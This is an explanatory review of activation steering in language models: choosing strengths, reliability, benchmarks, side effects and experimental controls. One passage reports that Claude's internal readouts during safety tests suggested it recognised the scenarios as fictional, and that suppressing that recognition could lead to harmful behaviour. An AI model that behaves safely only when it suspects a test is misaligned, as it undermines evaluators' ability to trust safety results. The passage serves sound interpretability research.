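A swap that redirects one answer shows that a model can use the new concept, but controlling a model requires the change to work nearly every time. Results so far are uneven. In Claude, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, but none of the swaps between number words did. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "Ottawa" after a one-token swap had made it name Australia as the country. Most studies of reliability test a simpler operation, adding a scaled vector αv to an activation, and the first difficulty is choosing α.

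### Too little and too much

Suppose an experimenter adds a France vector while a model answers the sushi question, to make it answer "Paris". Later layers may use the added concept to look up a capital, but the vector also directly raises the score of the word "France". In a toy example, each unit of strength raises the score of "Paris" by 2 and "France" by 3, and leaves "Tokyo" unchanged.

| Strength α | Scores: Tokyo, Paris, France | Probabilities: Tokyo, Paris, France |
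|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2, −3 | 98.2%, 1.8%, 0.0% |
| 1 | 6, 4, 0 | 87.9%, 11.9%, 0.2% |
| 3 | 6, 8, 6 | 10.7%, 78.7%, 10.7% |
| 8 | 6, 18, 21 | 0.0%, 4.7%, 95.3% |

"Paris" ranks first only at injection strengths between 2 and 5. Below 2, the answer stays the same. Above 5, the model writes "France" and will probably repeat it if the injection continues.

The usable range of strengths depends on the layer and the concept. At a layer where each unit of strength has half the effect, the range is 4 to 10. If a concept's own name gains 5 points per unit instead of 3, there is no usable range, because the top answer changes directly from "Tokyo" to the concept's name at a strength of 1.8.

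*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically. As steering strength grows, some tokens become more likely and then less likely, while others dominate at high strength. Real models mostly matched this prediction, but less well when the injection was in early layers. The curves were cleaner for an easy concept such as joy than for lying.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped the usable range in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* with 1.4 million steered texts, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model sorted the texts into three groups. With the prompt "What is machine learning?" and the concept of emojis, a weak injection gave an ordinary definition, a suitable one gave a definition with emojis, and an excessive one gave only a row of emojis.

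In all three models, the success rate rose with injection strength and then fell. The average was between 11 and 23 percent, depending on the model and how the vector was made. These averages appear to include strengths that were far too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But no single strength worked well in every case. Some concepts went from no effect to incoherent text over a small range of strengths, and others over a wide range. On two of the models, one kind of vector needed about 20 times the strength of the other.

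Larger models show the same trade-off. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expressed the concept better but eventually made the text less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model) both increased in Gemma 2 2B with the share of token positions that received the vector.

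### The same vector on different inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still push many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitude to being corrected. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation for one option from the average for the other. They added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.

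For each question, they plotted the score of the desired option minus the score of the other option against the steering strength, and fitted a straight line whose slope is the steerability. If half the questions in a set have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the vector steers the model away from the desired option on half the questions.

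Slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets nearly half the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced the letters A and B when they built the vectors, the models were easier to steer when the desired option was A on some sets and B on others.

Most vectors still worked with new instructions in the prompt, though on average less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

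*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same kind of vector, traces the failures to the example pairs used to compute it. For unreliable behaviours, the difference between the positive and negative activations varied in direction from pair to pair, so the average difference matched individual pairs poorly. For example, if one pair differs by (1, 2) and another by (1, −2), the average, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each. The positive and negative activations for these behaviours also overlapped along the average direction. An experimenter can check for both problems before injecting anything.

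### Old methods on new models

Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model that sees five pairs such as "France: Paris" will infer that it should supply capitals. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and a task vector is a whole activation copied from one. Either should make the model do the task when the prompt has no examples. The researchers used 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, and counted the combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered at least 90 percent of the accuracy achieved with five examples:

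- Function vectors with their standard settings did so in 20 percent of combinations.
- Function vectors with the best layer, strength and number of heads for each combination did so in 52 percent.
- Task vectors at the best layer did so in 35 percent.

The last two figures are generous because they rely on the best settings, which a user wouldn't know in advance. The assumption that a function vector needs only a handful of heads also failed in places. For capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

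The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with a logit-lens readout from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent, left Llama 3 8B at 32 percent and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44 to 39 percent. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to start rising at the same layer, so the comparison revealed little about which was true. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural difference to explain which models respond to steering and found none.

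Steering works better when the task is only to make a word more likely. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, studied 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they added a Paris vector to neutral prompts and measured how much the probability of words about Paris rose relative to words about Tokyo. A concept passed if its own vector had the intended effect, the vector for the contrasting concept had the opposite effect, and random vectors had neither effect.

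When researchers chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the share of 24 concepts that passed ranged from 71 to 100 percent across five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. With one fixed layer and strength for all five, the share ranged from 25 to 88 percent. The two procedures differ in other ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed setting distorts the results and can create a false trend. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer when the researchers used the same unscaled strength everywhere, but the injected vector was 12 percent as long as a typical activation in one model and 27 percent in another. The trend was no longer significant after they corrected for this and chose the layer properly.

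### Steering against prompting

Anyone who wants a model to write about a concept can also just ask. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The models answered ordinary instructions under each method, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

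score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero in any category makes the whole score 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. To make the test fair to steering, the researchers picked the best strength for each concept on half the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

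Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model). Only one method that changes activations came close, and it learns its direction from labelled examples. Features from sparse autoencoders did poorly. Taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept was among the best methods for detecting the concept, but not for steering towards it. A direction that works well for a readout may therefore work poorly for injection.

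Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name sparse autoencoder features, and got close to the fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark. So some of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes vectors whose strength varies from token to token to imitate a prompt's effect. They compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting was still better for complex instructions.

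*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that these gains came with side effects. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured the damage to knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one version of the token-by-token method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on a normalised scale of side effects. Any method that changed activations and expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage than prompting. The average gives eleven kinds of damage equal weight, so someone who cares about only one of them might rank the methods differently.

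Prompting also transferred better to other languages. When interventions built for English were applied to Gemma-2-2B with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while simple difference vectors kept 46 percent. Text steered with the vectors still expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but it was much less fluent and relevant.

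Both benchmarks concern topics and styles in free text and use Gemma models from 2024. They are good evidence against steering as a general replacement for prompts, but they don't test whether changing a model's internal representation of a country changes the capital it gives.

### Forecasting success with the logit lens

Trying every layer for every concept takes a lot of computation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes using the logit lens to forecast, with little computation, where steering will work. For each concept and layer, lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top token in the readout. If "London" ranks first at layer 22 for 20 of 100 prompts about London, the lens accuracy there is 0.2.

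The main test used 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold", with similar numbers of prompts and consistent wording. For each pair, it measured how much injecting the difference between the two groups' average activations raised the target's probability. Pairs with a higher peak lens accuracy were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, "Europe" and "Asia" had a peak accuracy of 41 percent, and injection raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. For "ancient" and "modern", both figures were zero.

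The forecast also helped to choose the layer. Injecting a Paris vector at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Injecting at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. The proposed explanation is that the injected vector must point towards the target's row in W_U, and the logit lens roughly measures whether it does. A trained probe did not help to choose a layer because it could tell the groups apart with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including early ones where injection had no effect.

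The forecast has several weaknesses:

- Many pairs had a lens accuracy near zero and almost no steering effect, which makes the correlation look stronger. Among pairs with an accuracy above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three models.
- When the study compared ordinary tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.
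- The pair "even" and "odd" had a lens accuracy of 27 percent, but injection raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. Multiplied by W_U, the injected vector ranked "odd" below 13,000th.
- For geography, the lens accuracy peaked at the final layer, where injection achieved 0.1 percent of the best possible effect. Excluding the final layer from the search fixed this.
- The study also counts "he" and "she" as a failure, because "she" was already likely before the injection. Its figures conflict, however, with a rise of 1.2 points in one place and 15.1 in another.

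The method's most important limit for two-hop questions is that it predicts only where a vector can promote the answer directly. An intermediate concept has to be changed earlier, while later layers can still use it. In Gemma-3-4B, replacing Texas with California worked at layer 21 of 34, but the logit lens typically shows little in that model before layer 26. An experimenter who waited for a good logit-lens readout could easily miss the layers where changing the country or state affects the answer.

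Fan and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from a steered model's first few tokens whether its full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. The classifier used a comparison of the steered and unsteered models' activations on those tokens. On concepts it hadn't seen, it reached an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough to shorten a search for the right steering strength, but too error-prone to replace checking the output.

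### What else the vector contains

A vector for France usually also contains components unrelated to the country. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction the model uses for France, and the remaining component, of size 0.6, makes the text more formal. If a prompt requires 2 units of France, the experimenter must use a strength of 2.5, which also adds 1.5 units of formality. A prompt that requires 5 units of France gets 3.75 units of formality. The proportions are the same, but the larger amount of formality may change the model's answer even if the smaller amount doesn't.

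A change at high strength is therefore weaker evidence about France than the same change at low strength. The side effects can also be hard to notice because they may appear in abilities that nobody tested.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours up and down in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The behaviours included refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a limit, then tested that same strength on new questions.

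| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour usually persisted in the retest, and most failures at the strictest limit came from lost accuracy. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a combination failed whenever the data couldn't rule out a loss above the limit.

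Settings chosen under the 3-point limit still lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not used to choose them, by an average of 10 percentage points. With only 64 problems, the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. The perplexity of ordinary text rose by 6.6 percent on average, and rose more where the injected vector was larger relative to the activation.

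The effects of steering also transferred unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text. Steering lowered and raised sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction increased the judge's average score for hallucination (made-up information) from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A vector that reduced hallucination in multiple-choice answers thus seems to have slightly increased it in free text, perhaps because disturbing the model made it less accurate in general.

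### Suppressing a word or changing the reasoning

In a long answer, steering can change a model's behaviour just by changing which words it writes. Each new word depends on the text before it, so a sentence such as "This looks like a test" influences the rest of the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readouts during safety tests of Claude sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", as if Claude had recognised the situation as artificial. Removing the J-lens vectors for these words could make Claude behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. Claude may have behaved well because it represented the situation as a test. But a J-lens vector is by definition the direction that promotes a word, so removing it also makes Claude less likely to write "fictional", and the rest of the answer may change because that remark is missing.

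Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs a model says it is being tested and never misbehaves, while in the other 60 it doesn't say this and misbehaves in 6. Now suppose an intervention directly removes only that remark, and the model then misbehaves at the same rate in all 100 runs as it did in those 60. It will misbehave in 10 runs, so the overall rate rises from 6 to 10 percent.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by leaving the activations alone and setting the probability of the words' tokens to zero at the output. If the behaviour changes just as much, suppressing the words is enough to explain it. The experimenter can also supply the same text up to the decisive moment in both conditions and compare only the next token. Looking only at runs without the remark is less convincing, because those runs may have differed from the start.

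The same doubt applies to the experiment in which Qwen3.6-27B gave a single answer more often after researchers pushed down the token for "most likely". It hardly applies to the spider question, where Claude answers "6" when "ant" replaces "spider", because that answer is a single token and isn't the word the injected vector promotes.

### Steering as an experimental probe

Steering can be a sound experiment even where it is a poor means of control. Suppose a swap redirects 20 of 50 answers, and random changes of the same size redirect none. That success rate is too low for a product, but the 20 answers are good evidence that the model can use the swapped concept on those prompts. The other 30 are uninformative because the vector may have been wrong. An experimenter can also keep the answers short, use a fixed set of prompts and discard settings that make the text incoherent, while a product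 has to handle whatever users write.

Prompting usually controls a model better than steering does, but it can't replace steering as a test of what the model represents. If someone writes "Assume that sushi comes from France" and the model answers "Paris", the model has followed an instruction. To learn whether it represents a country while answering the original question, the experimenter has to leave the question unchanged and change the activation.

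Raj's control experiments show that a vector's effect can be specific despite the side effects. On new questions, the chosen vectors raised the probability of the desired option by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no average effect. Raj also scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the chosen vectors did, and these didn't work either. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

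For a swap of Japan and France in the sushi question, a careful experiment includes at least these controls:

- Random directions of equal size, to find out how often any change of that size produces "Paris". A random vector may disturb the model less than a real one of the same length, so matching the disturbance on unrelated text is better still.
- An unrelated concept, such as a musical instrument in place of France. If "Paris" becomes more likely anyway, the effect isn't specific to France. The original swap should also leave the answer to a question about Korea unchanged.
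- A swap of the answer itself, Tokyo for Paris, at each of the same layers, to check whether the country vector is just bringing in the answer.
- A check on fluency, using the full continuation and not only the top token. "Paris" may rank first and be followed by "Paris Paris Paris".

The experimenter should choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and report the success rate on another. With 64 layers and ten strengths there are 640 settings, and the best of them will look good on a small set of questions partly by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen found a similar effect when they picked the individual neurons that responded most selectively to a concept. On new examples, those neurons were only about half as selective.
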